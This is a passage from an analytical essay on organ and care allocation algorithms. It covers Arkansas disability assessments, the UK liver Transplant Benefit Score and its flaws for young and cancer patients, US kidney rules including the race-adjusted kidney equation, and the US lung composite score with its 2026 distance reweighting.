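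Arkansas moved to a different system in 2019. De Liban told The Markup that the new assessment removed about 30% of the people who had previously qualified. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) describes the settlement of a later lawsuit over cuts to the same programme. The department also promised changes to prevent improper cuts.

In one respect, the Arkansas case is better evidence about care homes than the studies with Tetris or wooden blocks, because real people lost help they depended on. A home that bought a robot with a built-in need score could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If the supplier had left dementia out of the score, Irene would come last every evening, and staff who believed the score was objective might not question it. They would have an advantage over the Arkansas officials, because they would see her every day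 and could send the robot back.

Disputes of this kind continue. Dow (2026), a disabled writer citing an NBC News investigation from September, reports that almost 900 disabled people in Nebraska have faced similar cuts. Families there describe assessments full of mistakes and an unclear appeals process.

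## The UK liver allocation algorithm in use

Most adults in the UK who need a new liver are on a list that software re-sorts by Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) for each suitable donor. The TBS predicts how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one. This puts it one level higher on the scale of delegation than the Arkansas formula, which scored people's present condition. NHS Blood and Transplant has used the score since March 2018, long enough for doctors, patients and outside researchers to see its effects.

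### Why the UK moved to a benefit score

Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the older system in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Livers went to transplant centres according to the donor's geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. Centres usually measured need with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a fairly simple formula based on the blood levels of a few markers. A patient's chances therefore depended partly on which hospital's list they were on.

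In November 2013 the transplant service set up a working group to compare ways of offering livers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force since October 2025, the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. If survival were measured only from surgery, a hospital could report excellent results by operating only on its fittest candidates while its sicker patients died waiting. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, the slides that introduced the scheme to hospital staff, lists measuring success from the day a patient joins the list among the reasons for the change.

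A year later the group recommended ranking patients by benefit, which combines their need for a transplant with how well they would do after one.

### Which livers and patients the score covers

The TBS ranks patients only for livers from donors whom doctors have declared dead using brain-stem tests. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a hospital in the donor's zone, and surgeons there choose the recipient. These livers have about twice the risk of failing.

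Staff at the national hub offer a liver from a brain-stem-dead donor to other patients before it goes to the TBS list. Super-urgent patients come first, followed by children with hepatoblastoma (a childhood liver cancer) and a few other priority cases, and then people who also need a bowel, heart or lung. If the liver is good enough to split, a child or small adult has first claim on the left part.

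The software then randomly chooses between two lists. With 90% probability, it picks the list of people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver, and sorts it by TBS. With 10% probability, it picks the list of people with "variant syndromes" and sorts it by waiting time. Variant syndromes are conditions such as unbearable itching, which can make someone's life miserable without putting them at imminent risk of death. The 10% roughly matches the share of new patients who have these conditions.

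Other rules limit the score's effect. A patient on the TBS list must weigh within 20 kg of the donor. A liver of blood group O goes to suitable patients in group O before anyone in group A, whatever their scores.

The surgeon has 45 minutes to accept or decline an offer and can't take the liver for another patient on her list. Refusals are common. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, counts 9,915 offers to named patients since the scheme began, including 34 to one patient. Only 2,598 livers went to patients on the two lists through these offers, so most offers did not lead to a transplant for the person named.

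Of those 2,598 livers, 2,389 went to people on the TBS list. These made up a little over a third of the roughly 6,600 deceased-donor liver transplants in the period. Other rules, or a hospital's own choice, decided who received the rest.

### How the software calculates a score

The policy lists 16 characteristics of the patient and 6 of the donor. The patient characteristics include age, type of disease, blood tests of liver and kidney function, fluid in the abdomen and, for people with cancer, the number and size of tumours. The donor characteristics include age, diabetes and cause of death. *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, an essay by Narayanan, Wang and two other researchers who study automated decisions, counts 28 variables. The difference may come from later updates or another way of counting.

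Some of the listed characteristics currently have no effect. The type of donor makes no difference because the TBS handles only one type. In May 2023, after discussion in the scheme's monitoring committee, staff also set the weight on being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer, although it was statistically significant in the data. One plausible reason is that doctors control admissions, so a surgeon could have raised a patient's score by admitting her, much as some American centres misrepresented their patients' health.

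The calculation has four steps:

1. One model predicts the patient's chance of still being alive at each point in the next five years without a transplant.
2. Another model predicts the same thing if the patient receives this particular liver.
3. The software turns each set of chances into an expected number of years alive, out of a possible five.
4. It subtracts the figure without a transplant from the figure with one.

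Both are Cox models, a standard tool of medical statistics. A Cox model starts from a baseline survival curve, which gives the proportion of reference patients still alive at each time, and adjusts it for the individual:

Survival at time *t* = (baseline survival at time *t*)^*r*

*r* = e^(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

The *x* values are the patient's characteristics, and the *b* values are weights that statisticians estimate from the records of earlier patients. If *r* is 2, the patient faces twice the baseline risk of death at any moment. If 80% of reference patients would be alive after a year, this patient's chance of surviving the year is 0.8², or 64%.

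The expected years alive are the area under the survival curve. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant. If the deaths were spread evenly, the average patient would be alive for 5 × (1 + 0.85)/2 = 4.6 of those five years. Deaths soon after surgery lower the average slightly.

The models have separate versions for patients with and without cancer. The software calculates each score to five decimal places, which is far more precise than any survival forecast can be. If two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number goes first.

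### The five-year limit

Nothing that happens after five years affects the score. Someone who would live for another 40 years with a new liver gets no more credit than someone who would live for six. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the developers chose five years because their data went no further.

Suppose a liver suits both Leila, who is 30, and Martin, who is 62. These figures are invented.

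| | Years alive without a transplant | Years alive with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila, over five years | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Martin, over five years | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Leila, over twenty years | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Martin, over twenty years | 1.8 | 10 | 8.2 |

Martin gets the offer because the software compares what each patient would gain over five years, and he would gain more. Leila would gain more over twenty years, so using that period would reverse the order without any change in either patient.

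The example also shows why a five-year benefit score mostly measures need. Within five years, Leila's and Martin's figures with a transplant differ by only 0.6, because most people live that long after surgery. Their figures without one differ by 1.5, and this larger difference determines their order. Narayanan and colleagues make the same point about the real score. Expected survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients, so it hardly affects the ranking. The scheme's designers justified it by its forecasts of benefit, but it works mainly as a new measure of need.

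A service could defend putting Martin first because he will probably die within two years without this liver, while Leila has some time to wait for another. This is the argument for treating the sickest first, which Persad and colleagues reject when the shortage is permanent. Leila's turn may come only once she is as ill as Martin is now. A service that relied on this argument would also have to tell the public that it was ranking patients by urgency. NHS Blood and Transplant instead says the scheme helps to place each organ with the patient most likely to benefit, and expected it to increase the life-years gained from transplants.

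In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group pointed out to the service that the limit undercounted the years a young person loses by dying. It added that children had priority for some livers but young adults would have to compete with everyone else, and that they could miss out on careers and families because of long waits. The service launched the score with the limit in place and kept the limit when it updated the models in 2022.

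### Age and the order of the list

The public learned about the dispute from a Financial Times investigation in November 2023, which Narayanan and colleagues summarise. The newspaper followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis, who found out by accident that an algorithm would rank her. Her liver doctors knew little about it. No doctor could override the score, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator made by a team led by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and saw how much her age counted against her. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

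Better evidence came in 2024 from a modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues. Seven patient groups quote its conclusion in a joint submission, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The predicted benefit of a transplant rises with the patient's age. For some older patients who aren't ill enough to meet the UK's minimum criteria for joining the list, it exceeds the benefit predicted for many younger patients with severe disease (a UKELD score above 60). Someone who favoured giving livers to the sickest first would find this hard to accept, because that rule would put those younger patients ahead, at least as UKELD measures sickness.

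A modelling study is strong evidence about the formula, because researchers can enter the same patient at 30 and at 60 and compare the results. It is weaker evidence about how long young people wait, because they can also get a liver outside the TBS list. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's reply to the later review, calls the livers that hospitals allocate themselves a lifeline for some of these patients. Relying on these livers is an uneasy remedy, since they are the ones with about twice the risk of failing.

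According to the monitoring report, the median age of adults joining the list has stayed between 54 and 56, about where it was before the scheme. But the age mix of people who received livers from brain-stem-dead donors has varied significantly between periods (p = 0.00066). The test cannot show which ages gained or whether the score was the cause.

Narayanan and colleagues offer three remedies. The service could collect more and better data, adjust the ranking so that the ages of recipients match what society thinks right, or stop using age in the models. They like the last one least, though they think it might be easiest to defend to non-experts. Dropping age would help Leila if she and Martin had the same test results, because her youth would no longer count as a reason she can wait. But the score would still not count any years she lived after the fifth.

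A longer forecast addresses that fault, and the patient groups argue that the service now has enough data to make one. They are probably right about a ten-year forecast. A twenty-year forecast would have to rely on data from people who had their transplants two decades ago, when surgery and drugs were different. It would also move many people of Martin's age well down the list. Some people would call that ageism, so the decision to lengthen the forecast is both moral and statistical.

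### Patients with liver cancer

Attia, Rowe and colleagues published the letter *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* in The Lancet in March 2023. Other things being equal, the software predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than patients who didn't have cancer, which lowered the cancer patients' scores. In the first three years of the scheme, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, people with cancer rarely received livers through the TBS.

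This is probably because statisticians built the models for the two groups from different sets of patients. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a woman with chronic liver disease can expect to be alive for 2.0 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, a score of 2.5. Then a scan finds a small tumour. When staff update her record, the software switches to the cancer models, which predict 3.4 years without a transplant and 4.3 with one. Her score drops to 0.9 although her health has got worse. Each model could look sensible when checked alone, so a statistician would find the fault only by running the same patients through both.

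Narayanan and colleagues compare this to an older model that predicted a lower risk of complications from pneumonia for people with asthma. The data did show this pattern, but only because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Staff caught the error before anyone used the model.

Raj and colleagues replied to the letter in The Lancet. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they wrote that young people with cancer have more stable livers and don't do well after an early transplant, because the cancer comes back. This may be a good reason to rank some cancer patients lower, but it doesn't justify the model. The software already had the blood tests that show how well a liver is working, and when two patients have the same results, a tumour should not add to the life expectancy of one of them. The risk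 of the cancer returning belongs in the model's other forecast, which is for survival after surgery.

According to the same comment, the critics had proposed using MELD, another score of disease severity, and Qu and Schmelzle replied that it has its own problems with cancer patients. A formula that measures how badly a liver is failing can leave out the danger from a tumour in a liver that still works.

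NHS Blood and Transplant had changed the models in October 2022, five months before the letter appeared. To its credit, it had found the problem through its own monitoring, but the correction came four and a half years after the scheme began. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the correction had worked.

### Deaths on the waiting list

The main argument for the scheme is that it reduces deaths. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies found it saves more lives than the system it replaced, and the patient groups accept that fewer people now die waiting for a transplant.

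The monitoring report's findings are more mixed. It counts adults who, within a year of joining the list, died or came off it because their condition had worsened.

| | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Died or became too ill within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Died or became too ill within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

Each range covers several yearly groups of patients. The best years under the scheme were clearly better than any earlier year, but the worst were no better than before. The pandemic, when several hospitals temporarily stopped adult transplants, may explain some of the variation.

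Survival after the operation has not changed significantly at 90 days or at one year. This is evidence against the reasonable fear that the scheme would waste more livers by sending them to sicker people. It doesn't show whether each transplant now adds more years of life, the scheme's other aim, because most of those years come after the first.

It is also unclear how much of any improvement is due to the score, because the UK introduced national sharing and the new formula on the same day. National sharing alone could give a very sick patient a liver that would once have gone to a healthier patient in another region. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the gains come from national sharing, a better measure of need, or both. A simulation could separate the effects by ranking the same national list first by UKELD and then by the TBS. If the two rankings produced similar numbers of deaths,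 it would be hard to justify a formula that so few doctors understood.

### The argument against predictive optimisation

Narayanan, Wang, Kapoor and Barocas approached the liver scheme with a broader argument they had made in an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*. They hold that using predictions to make decisions about individuals has flaws that recur across fields, and that institutions should often reject the practice. One of their examples is bail, where a judge may keep a defendant in jail because of what a model predicts he might do, even though the prediction is hardly better than a coin flip.

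They don't put transplantation in the same class. Someone has to choose among patients who all have good claims, and has to do it quickly. Health is also easier to predict than crime. So they do not object to forecasting as such. Their case against the TBS runs roughly like this:

1. Designers start from something that matters, such as how much life a patient would gain.
2. They seldom have good data on it, so they predict something close to it, such as the life gained within five years.
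3. The difference between the two can change who gets the organ.
4. People who check an algorithm for fairness tend to look at the facts that go into it and overlook what it predicts.

They call the difference a *target-construct mismatch*, and the TBS is a clear case of one. The transplant service's public material prominently listed the patient and donor characteristics, but a reader of that list would not have learned that the forecasts stopped at five years. The working group chose to allocate livers by benefit, but a decision about data made the score closer to a measure of urgency. Choosing the rule and leaving only the prediction to software therefore does not fully keep people in charge.

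Their essay also claims that automation favours utilitarian ethics, because computers are suited to adding up benefits but not to handling other values. Trivedi gives the example of his patients, who thought the ranking especially unfair because younger people had often had liver disease since birth or childhood, while older people had more often developed it through drinking. No committee would want to set a penalty for drinking, so a formula leaves the question out.

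This claim is less persuasive. A utilitarian would count all of Leila's years, and by Narayanan and colleagues' own account the score mostly measures need. Leaving out blame may also be wise and not just convenient, since a committee that marked patients down for drinking would be acting much as the Seattle committees did. The essay's call for a public debate about the ethics of such schemes before anyone automates them is more persuasive, and Daniels and Sabin's conditions would support it.

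The reader who described the Lancet replies also objected that the old rule was statistical too, and that the essay seemed to dislike the new one only for having more variables. The same reader thought it misleading to call Cox regression "AI". The label matters little to a patient, but the number of variables does. When a rule uses only a few blood markers, a doctor can tell a patient roughly what would move her up the list. The doctors Meredith asked could not do that with the TBS. People can still examine a complicated formula without following its mathematics if they are allowed to try it, as with the calculator Meredith found.

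NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme by arguing in its policy that equity and justice require every centre to use the same criteria. The policy also mentions annual meetings where patient groups discussed the principles. The patient groups acknowledge that the scheme was not designed to make different groups wait equally long. This is a fair reply to a complaint about waiting times alone, since a sicker group ought to wait less, but it doesn't address the modelling study's finding that the formula ranked some severely ill young people below older people who were less ill.

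### The formal review

In March 2025, the British Liver Trust asked patients in *Your voice matters* (2025) for their views on NHS Blood and Transplant's formal review of the scheme. The review would recommend whether to keep the scheme as it was or change it, and the service's medical director and senior managers would make the final decisions.

The seven patient groups sent their joint submission in April, and 103 people signed it within a week. They asked for an independent check of the formula, a clearer explanation of it, a review of how it weighs age, and a ranking that takes account of quality of life. One person who had a transplant at 39 described waiting more than three years and being too ill in the later part to work or do much besides sleep on the sofa. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had planned a suicide in case life got any worse. Such suffering doesn't affect a score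 that counts only expected years alive unless it also makes death more likely.

On 23 September 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant presented draft recommendations to charities, patients and the public at two webinars advertised in PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025). PSC Support's written reply six days later describes the main proposals.

| Draft recommendation | Problem it addresses | PSC Support's answer |
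|---|---|---|
| Stop using age as an "unadjusted variable" | The formula favours older patients | Strongly in favour |
| Score need by quality of life and further clinical measures as well as UKELD | Risk of death misses much of what patients go through | In favour, and against a needs-based score without them |
| Start an appeals process immediately | Patients can't challenge their place | In favour, if everyone can use it |
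| Provide a tool for calculating scores | Patients can't see their own score | In favour, since appeals depend on it |
| Put cancer and variant syndromes into one system, with standard extra points for some diagnoses | Separate lists and models | In favour, and wants points for any group at a disadvantage |
| Make the score simpler and easier to change | Agreed changes have waited for years | In favour, with proper funding and computer systems |

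The draft seems to move away from predicted benefit towards an openly needs-based score. Since the TBS already measured mostly need, this would bring the stated principle closer to what the software does. It would also return some of the choice to people, who would have to decide how many points a diagnosis is worth. That will be hard, because PSC Support agrees with the review that nobody has yet validated a good way to measure quality of life for this purpose. PSC Support also speaks for only one group of patients, and extra points for one group move everyone else down the list. A committee that sets the points will therefore have to listen to groups without an organised charity too.

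The charity is mainly worried about the period before a new scheme is shown not to put any group at an unfair disadvantage. Until then, it wants hospitals to keep choosing who gets the livers they now allocate themselves.

In the December issue of *Medical Director Bulletin*, the service's newsletter for clinicians, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete. He thanked the review committee and Douglas Thorburn, a co-author of Allen and colleagues' paper on the scheme. Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford were to lead the next phase, putting the recommendations into effect. Rowe co-wrote both the Lancet letter on cancer and the 2024 study on age, so one of the scheme's best-informed critics is now helping to replace it. Mumford heads the service's studies of donation and transplantation.

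The score itself appears not to have changed since. The policy that took effect in October 2025 raised the number of livers a centre can accept at one time from three to four and revised the criteria for splitting a liver, but kept the TBS. A month later, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that statisticians were still working out what the recommendations would do. In July 2026 the service's website still described the TBS as the way it matched livers to patients. (It did change its heart rules in December 2026, to give children more priority for adult hearts, as The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports.)

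Patients have good reason to be impatient, as PSC Support says that some changes the service's own advisers had agreed were still not in place after more than five years. But the service also has reason to test a new score before using it. In September 2019, an untested change was accidentally included in the liver software along with a new kidney scheme. It changed the number of patients on the lists for named offers, and staff took eight days to remove it.

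## Kidney, lung and heart allocation rules and how they were corrected

The faults in the UK liver score were in its survival forecasts, which few people could inspect. Rules for other organs have had simpler faults. The American lung score gave one blood group too few points, a standard kidney test made Black patients look healthier than they were, and British children waited behind adults for adult hearts. Some of these errors lasted for years even though anyone could read the rules.

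In the United States, committees of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) draft the allocation rules. The committees include doctors, patients and donors' relatives. The public can normally comment on a draft before OPTN's board votes on it, and the federal agency HRSA oversees the process.

### The US kidney rule of 2014

*Voices in the Code* (Robinson, 2022) describes how OPTN spent about ten years replacing its old kidney rule, which gave most kidneys to whoever had waited longest. The old rule was easy to explain but wasteful. A kidney that might have worked for decades could go to someone with few years to live, while a young patient could get one that soon failed and have to rejoin the list.

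In 2007 the kidney committee presented an alternative called *life years from transplant*. It would have ranked patients mainly by predicted benefit, much as the UK later did for livers, but would have counted benefit beyond five years. Owen, who stands to gain 18 years from a kidney, would have ranked above Ruth, who stands to gain 7. Critics objected that older patients would have little chance of a kidney however long they had waited. Some also doubted that anyone could forecast so far ahead, or explain the formula to a patient. The committee dropped the proposal.

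In 2011 the committee suggested giving most kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials warned that this might break the law against age discrimination, so it dropped that proposal too.

The rule that took effect in December 2014 is a compromise. It grades each kidney by how long it will probably last, and each adult by expected survival after a transplant, estimated only from age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. The best 20% of kidneys go first to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival. The other kidneys are allocated mainly by waiting time, with extra priority for groups such as patients who are hard to match. Ruth would get separate priority for having given a kidney to her brother. Without that priority, Owen would rank ahead of her for one of the best kidneys if he were in the top 20% of patients, and she would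 rank ahead of him for most of the others because she has waited five years and he has waited one.

The figure of 20% is roughly what people who disagreed could accept, and no theory of justice yields it. Daniels and Sabin would expect a fair procedure to produce this kind of compromise. It gives up some of the years of life that the 2007 proposal would have gained, and the wasteful rule stayed in force while people argued about its replacement.

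Kidneys still appear to be allocated under an amended version of this rule. The largest amendment came in 2021, when OPTN replaced local donation areas with circles extending 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital. OPTN has long planned to allocate kidneys by a composite score like the one it uses for lungs, but by 2025 its committees had shifted much of their attention to kidneys that are unused or given to patients out of order. Work on a similar score for hearts has also slowed. Medindia's *Pediatric Heart Transplant Paradox* reported in April 2026 that federal contracting delays were holding it up.

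### A kidney test that adjusted for race

The 2014 rule relies heavily on waiting time, so the date when a patient's waiting time begins matters. For a patient not yet on dialysis, it begins once she is on the list and her kidney function has fallen to 20 or below, on a scale where a healthy young adult scores about 100.

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. From 1999, the standard equations raised the estimate if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the original studies had, on average, better kidney function than other participants with the same level of creatinine. A widely used version from 2009 multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.159.

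Suppose Angela, who is Black, is losing 2 points of kidney function a year. When her unadjusted estimate reaches 20, the laboratory reports 23.2, so her waiting time does not start. It starts about 16 months later, when her unadjusted estimate has fallen to about 17.3. A white patient with identical blood tests would have started accruing waiting time when the estimate reached 20.

The mistake was in the equation used to estimate kidney function, not in the allocation formula. Testing the ranking software would not have revealed it, because the software correctly sorted patients by the dates in their records. The committee that debated the 2014 rule for a decade had adopted the equation from ordinary medicine. Although medical journals had published the race adjustment and many laboratory reports showed separate results for Black patients and everyone else, this publicity did not prompt anyone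 to look for the fault.

Medical students and kidney specialists campaigned against the adjustment. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation that leaves out race, and in 2022 OPTN barred transplant programmes from using the old equations to decide when a patient's waiting time began. That helped future patients but left Angela 16 months behind. So from January 2023, OPTN required every kidney programme to find the Black patients on its list whom the old equations had delayed, and to apply to restore their lost waiting time.

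### The effect of restoring waiting time

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that they analysed 181,314 kidney candidates, 31.1% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received adjustments, with a median of 1.7 years. The adjustments totalled 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 years per person, so some patients had lost far more than the median.

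The researchers used an *interrupted time series*, which fits a trend to the months before a policy, projects it forward, and compares the projection with what happened. Among Black candidates, transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 a month. Among all other candidates, the initial change was 0.6 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant, and transplants then declined by the same amount each month.

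The comparison group makes it less likely that a larger supply of kidneys caused the rise, since other candidates should then have benefited too. Rates later fell by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that the cause of the decline was not specific to the policy. The sudden rise is also consistent with the policy, because a patient who gains two years of waiting time moves up the list that day.

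The method cannot rule out another change at about the same time that affected mainly Black patients. One obvious candidate is OPTN's ban on the old equations only months earlier. But the ban would probably have worked more gradually, by letting people join the list sooner, so it is a poor explanation for a jump. The restored time probably caused most of the increase.

It is harder to tell who received fewer kidneys as a result. If the supply had been fixed, a rise of 5.3 per 1,000 among Black candidates would have required a fall of about 2.4 per 1,000 among the others, who were more than twice as numerous. The study found no significant fall, but supply was not fixed, and a loss that small is hard to detect. Such a loss would not count against the policy, because the patients who moved down had been ahead only because of the error. The remedy did not help people who had died before 2023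 or whose doctors never referred them.

### How the US lung score works

Donor lungs in the United States were once allocated by waiting time alone. In 1995 the transplant service credited patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills quickly, with an extra 90 days, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. A Lung Allocation Score followed in 2005, which combined forecasts of survival with and without a transplant. Under that system, a very sick patient just outside a geographic boundary still came after healthier patients inside it. Lungs have had a composite score since March 2023.

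OPTN (2021) proposed replacing these hard boundaries with a single score that combines distance with the other factors. The weights below add up to 100. The last column shows them after an emergency change that took effect in May 2026.

| Part of the score | What earns points | 2023 weight | 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | Few expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
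| Post-transplant outcomes | Many expected days alive in the five years after one | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | A blood group, antibodies or height that few donors suit | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | Joining the list before age 18 (20 of the original points) or having been a living donor (5) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | A short distance from the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

Valapour et al. explain that, to set the weights, OPTN asked people to choose between options. From their choices it inferred weights of 15% for biology and 20% for patient access, though the final score gave patient access 25%. For urgency, survival after surgery and distance, OPTN's committee also wanted simulations of the effects of different weights.

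Statistical models forecast the two survival figures from facts such as age, diagnosis, oxygen use and how far the patient can walk in six minutes. If *d* is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without new lungs, and *s* the number in the five years after a transplant, the original formulas were:

Urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

Outcome points = 25 × *s*/1,826

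The second formula is a straight line, so each extra day counts the same. The first is a steep curve. A patient who can expect 300 days gets 0.8 points, one who can expect 180 days gets 4.3, and one who can expect only 30 gets 18.9. The published weights for urgency and outcome are equal, but for most patients urgency is worth only a few points, and it becomes decisive only when death is close.

### Results since 2023

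Simulations on patients from 2018 and 2019 had predicted that a score of this kind would reduce deaths on the waiting list by 36% to 47%, according to Physician's Weekly. RT Magazine reports that deaths and removals from the list did fall, with the largest gains among the sickest patients. MedPath's *New Lung Allocation System Reduces Waitlist Deaths by 75% Since 2023 Implementation* gives a fall from 11.2% to 4.1% overall, and from 34.5% to 6.5% among the most urgent 5%. (The overall fall is 63%, not the 75% in the headline.)

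The score cannot explain all of the improvement, because these figures compare it with the system before 2017, the year OPTN replaced local donation areas for lungs with a wider circle. The supply of lungs also matters. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* reports that surgeons performed 3,340 lung transplants from deceased donors in 2024, while 3,710 people joined the list. With about nine transplants for every ten new patients, almost any sensible rule will leave fewer people to die waiting than it would for kidneys. Still, the fall among the most urgent patients is so large, and so close to what the designers intended, that the score probably caused a good part of it.

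The score also put patients with blood group O at a greater disadvantage than the simulations had predicted. These patients can normally accept organs only from group O donors, but group O lungs can go to almost anyone. The old system protected them by giving priority to recipients with the donor's blood group. The new score replaced that priority with a few points, and transplants for group O patients dropped. OPTN raised the points for group O patients in September 2023, about six months after the launch.

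NHS Blood and Transplant took four and a half years to correct the liver models for cancer patients. OPTN's error was easier to see because blood group is on every patient's record and anyone could count transplants by group. It was also simpler to fix, because the composite score let OPTN change a row in a table, while the liver service had to refit its survival models.

### Organs offered out of order

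Patients depend on committees to set the ranking and on staff to follow it. Local procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, sometimes skip the list and make an "open offer" to a hospital that is likely to accept. The hospital then picks one of its own patients.

*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) reports that such allocations were around 1% in the past and have since "skyrocketed". A New York Times investigation published in February 2025 found that staff had skipped patients for nearly one in five transplants from deceased donors in 2024, and that these organs disproportionately went to white and Asian patients and to college graduates. The disparity could have arisen without anyone intending it, because open offers favour hospitals that can respond at once, and their patients may differ from those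 who wait elsewhere.

Procurement staff defend skipping patients as a way to avoid wasting organs. Suppose 20 surgeons in turn each take half an hour to decline a mediocre kidney. After those ten hours the kidney has deteriorated, and the next surgeon is more likely to refuse it too. Giving it straight to a hospital that wants it could save a life and do little harm to the skipped patients, because their surgeons would have declined it. This is a good defence of occasional exceptions, but it is much weaker when they make up one transplant in five, because staff can always say afterwards that an organ was about to go to waste, and patients rarely learn that they were skipped.

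*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* accepts that some exceptions may be necessary but objects to each organisation deciding for itself when to make them. It recommends using a model instead to decide when open offers begin and who receives them. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) is about similar automation for kidneys. A fixed trigger could at least be audited, though hospitals might learn to refuse early offers in the hope of receiving an open one later. Automating exceptions would also delegate more to the machine than ranking does, since the software would determine when to depart from the ranking.

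### The emergency change to the lung score

In October 2025, HRSA reported that out-of-order allocation of lungs had risen since the scoring system began in 2023. On 20 November, OPTN's board responded with an emergency change that raised the weight on distance from 10% to 15% and reduced the other weights proportionally (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, 2025). The board reasoned that if fewer and closer hospitals appeared at the top of each list, staff would have less reason to depart from its order. The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently following public comment.

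OPTN also redrew the distance scale, which increased the effect of distance on a patient's score. Under the old formulas, a patient 600 nautical miles from the donor scored 1.9 points less than one 40 miles away. The gap is now 5.0 points. For a patient 1,000 miles away, it has grown from 2.8 points to 11.0.

Suppose Denise and Carlos, both adults in blood group O, could use the same lungs. Denise is 40 nautical miles away and can expect to live 180 days of the next year without them. Carlos is 600 miles away and can expect to live 120. Each can expect to live 1,400 of the 1,826 days in the five years after a transplant, and neither gets points for height or antibodies.

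| | Denise, 2023 | Carlos, 2023 | Denise, 2026 | Carlos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 4.28 | 8.00 | 4.04 | 7.55 |
| Outcome | 19.17 | 19.17 | 18.10 | 18.10 |
| Blood group | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Distance | 9.99 | 8.10 | 14.76 | 9.75 |
| Total | 38.44 | 40.27 | 41.62 | 40.12 |

The change moves the lungs from Carlos, who is sicker, to Denise, who is nearer. That could be right if the long flight would damage the lungs or if staff would otherwise have ignored the list. But in the earlier simulations, waiting-list deaths fell more when distance had a lower weight, which is a reason to worry about the change.

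Most of the comments quoted on OPTN's consultation page, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, oppose the change. William Simmons, who nearly died waiting for a transplant, objects that the board ignored its lung committee's unanimous opposition and held no public consultation first. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct a lung programme in Florida, argue that counting five-year survival in the score already disadvantages older people with scarred lungs, many of whom depend on lungs from far away. Young people, by contrast, complain about the UK liver score.

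An anonymous transplant physician writes that public scrutiny alone had already returned out-of-order lung allocation to its earlier level. If so, enforcing the old order would have been enough. OPTN plans to publish the share of lungs allocated out of order before and after the change, which should show whether the physician is right. OPTN concedes that the new weights will not end the practice. The 2023 score probably did not cause the problem, because staff allocating kidneys were also skipping patients, under a much older rule.

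Neeraj Sinha, another commenter, points out that the board used an emergency procedure for a change that took effect almost six months later, on 7 May 2026. He also notes that the change cut the points for blood group O, which OPTN had raised in 2023 to correct its own mistake. He would rather have the system stop offering hospitals organs from the kinds of donor they nearly always decline. That seems better, because it would save the lost hours without moving Carlos down the list. Instead, after staff departed from the published order, the board moved that order closer to what staff found convenient.

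### Children and adult hearts in the UK

The American change cut the points for being a child from 20 to 18.89. Later in 2026, the UK gave children more priority for hearts. NHS Blood and Transplant had generally offered hearts from child donors to children first, and hearts from donors aged 16 or over to urgent adults first. This put children at a disadvantage because very few children become donors, so most hearts were offered to urgent adults first.

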